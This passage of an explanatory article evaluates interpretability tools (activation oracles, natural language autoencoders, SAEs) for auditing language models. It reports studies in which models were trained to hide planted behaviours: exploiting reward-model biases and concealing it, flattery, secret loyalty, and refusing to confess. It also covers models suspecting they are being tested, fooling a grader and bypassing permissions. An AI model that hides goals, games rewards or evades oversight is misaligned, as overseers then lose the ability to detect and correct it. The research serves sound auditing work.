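Training rewards an NLA for useful descriptions, even if they are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. A false detail like this may still help the reconstructor if activations for texts about the chronicle resemble activations for texts about Korean records in general. The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code in ordinary-looking words, or the verbaliser could add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

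Another problem with oracles is that a question can suggest its answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrong, and training had not taught them to express uncertainty. For oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple changes in a question's wording shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. Their minimal training recipe may have made this worse.

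An oracle can give a correct answer that doesn't reflect what the chatbot inferred. If an applicant's message mentions that she is a nurse, the oracle might recover the word "nurse" from the activations and infer on its own that the applicant is probably a woman, even if the chatbot never made that inference. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a later attempt to improve the training recipe, calls this problem text inversion and lists it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

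### The makers' own checks

To rule out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The text didn't contain the answers, and neither did the oracle's training, which used the original model. On three open models, the oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35 per cent of the time. Oracles can therefore extract information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers in this test were wrong.

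Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered descriptions, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

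They also tested whether descriptions were causally connected to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

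Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to check because nobody can observe the belief. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even implausible descriptions false, since they might be right about the underlying computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one such belief, a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They applied an NLA to 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as suspicious if any description mentioned a test. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 real evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts met it, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

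Measured suspicion also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious. In one evaluation, though, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it. An auditor can use the measure to compare conditions, but can't read it as the probability the model assigns to being in a test.

### Audits of planted behaviour

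In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has to find it. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on several such models. Some had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models followed an instruction hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and the oracle scored 59 per cent on these, compared with 52 per cent for the earlier method. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that used only prompts.

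In Anthropic's 2025 game, designed by Marks and colleagues, a hidden motive connected many small behaviours in a model. The version used to test NLAs had a Claude Haiku 3.5 model trained to seek high scores from the reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

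Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could use different combinations of tools to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited these biases. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped when the agent could search all the training data. It did not help when the agent could search only the part used for initial training, because the agent quickly found the Oxford documents there. SAEs didn't reliably help in any combination. The NLA clearly helped only with finding the motive, and it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agent found.

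Two features of this test probably favour the NLA. The researchers extended an earlier marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old scheme undervalued such evidence. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters already contained information about the invented study. A description that connects chocolate to reward-model bias could come from that information rather than from the activation. Researchers could check this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe. If the description still mentioned reward models, that content would be coming from the verbaliser.

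In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Combining the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

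The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
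| Supplying the start of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Altering activations to promote honesty | 22.3 |

In the three best methods, the helper model writes a varied set of prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results, without examining the target's internals.

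Tools that used the model's internals worked best on the easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with five such tools and 40.2 per cent without them. On models trained on conversations, it was about 34 per cent either way. Activation oracles were among the best of the five and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

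Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools with informative outputs did not always help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, couldn't separate useful outputs from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A designer therefore has to test an interpreter with the person or agent who will use it.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A planted behaviour gives researchers a known answer, but it may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Four of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to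 fail.

Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and explains behaviours in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have another model read the responses, flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
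3. **Investigate.** Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

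The agent suspected that the names of the two numbers caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, it occurred in 57 per cent. The agent then showed Gemma the function alone, which left the error rate at 93 per cent and ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the numbers actually did reduced the rate only to 73 per cent.

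Karvonen and colleagues used only CHIVE's measured results, not its written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many probably contain errors. From each investigation, they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought them worth testing.

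A second agent then read the transcript and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The scores are areas under the curve, as in the InterpBench tests of circuit-finding tools, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
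|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini's score much worse. The tools also didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when agents were allowed more tool calls. Another AI model spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. SAE features had given no reliable help in Pando either.

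### Naming the cause without the causal link

The agents did use the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its answer on 8 to 16 per cent of claims when given a tool, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most reversals were to "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

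Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that the tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never said that the feature caused the behaviour. In the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims, they found an explicit causal statement for only 3. For the random-number error, the NLA described Gemma as generating a number between "min" and "max". This helped the agent suspect the names, but it didn't establish that renaming them would remove the error.

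Weaker hints were common. At least one description supported the proposed cause for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. But adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript alone raised its score by only 0.001.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma used "xqc", the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would not matter. But when CHIVE changed it, Gemma stopped choosing xqc.

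Finding planted behaviours depends less on this causal step. If a model hides the secret word "tree", an auditor can search the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In the random-number case, the prompt contained the cause along with many other possible causes, and the task was to pick the right one.

Defenders of NLAs often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test. To see how much NLAs add, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 6 of 10 attempts. An NLA might still be useful for scanning many transcripts when nobody has yet noticed which behaviours need explaining.

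### What the result means for system cards

Developers publish system cards to report how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic uses activation readers in some of its system cards to investigate what a model believed when it misbehaved. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues discuss this use in a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper.

They describe CHIVE as an imperfect substitute for such investigations. Most of its behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas an investigation in a system card might concern a model that writes code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviours may be represented more clearly in the activations. Anyone who can run the model can find CHIVE's answers by editing the prompt, so nobody needs an interpreter for these cases. The test excludes methods that change activations because they could come close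 to running the same experiment as editing the prompt.

These differences limit how far the negative result extends, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in harder cases. A system card might report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Readers will find this reassuring only if they infer that the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate. That inference is a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only suggestive. Ideally, developers would test such claims by changing the prompt or activations. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend that system cards separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript, because most case studies don't make this comparison.

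A commenter on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, apparently co-author Samuel Marks, argues that these tools are best used elsewhere. For instance, a model might avoid causing serious harm only because it suspects a test. Researchers could in principle check this with a more realistic test, but it is very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill somebody. The argument is reasonable, but the tools' errors are also hardest to detect in such cases. The commenter also calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result lowered their opinion of the tools.

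### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B transcripts of their own responses and asked them to judge claims that a given edit would change their behaviour. They trained each model on more than 36,000 such claims, half of them true.

Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on a different source of prompts. They scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without training. When the researchers included claims about behaviours with vaguer causes, the trained models did slightly better than Opus.

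They then tried a kind of question that was not in the training data. The models answered either exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, or questions about whether somebody had behaved badly, with the user's own view attached. Each model then had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. Each table cell gives the percentage of real influences that the model detected, then the percentage of false alarms.

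| Model and question | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's view | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's view | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Training helped in all four cases, though unevenly. Before training, the smaller model always answered "yes" when asked whether the user's view had changed its answer. It then learned to tell when the view had changed its answer and when it hadn't. The larger model still missed 89 per cent of the examples in which the user's view had changed its answer. Its probabilities ranked the examples better than these figures suggest, but an auditor who accepted its "no" would usually be misled.

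Training the models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits. They made stronger models less accurate because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Training may also change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. A penalty on such changes kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour nearly the same but did not improve the predictions.

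The models' success doesn't seem to depend on special access to their own internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An earlier study of hints found that the same two models had an advantage when predicting themselves, so the question remains open. If the new result holds, the regulator would not need the bank to retrain its chatbot. She could edit applicants' messages, record how the advice changed, and train a separate model to predict those changes.
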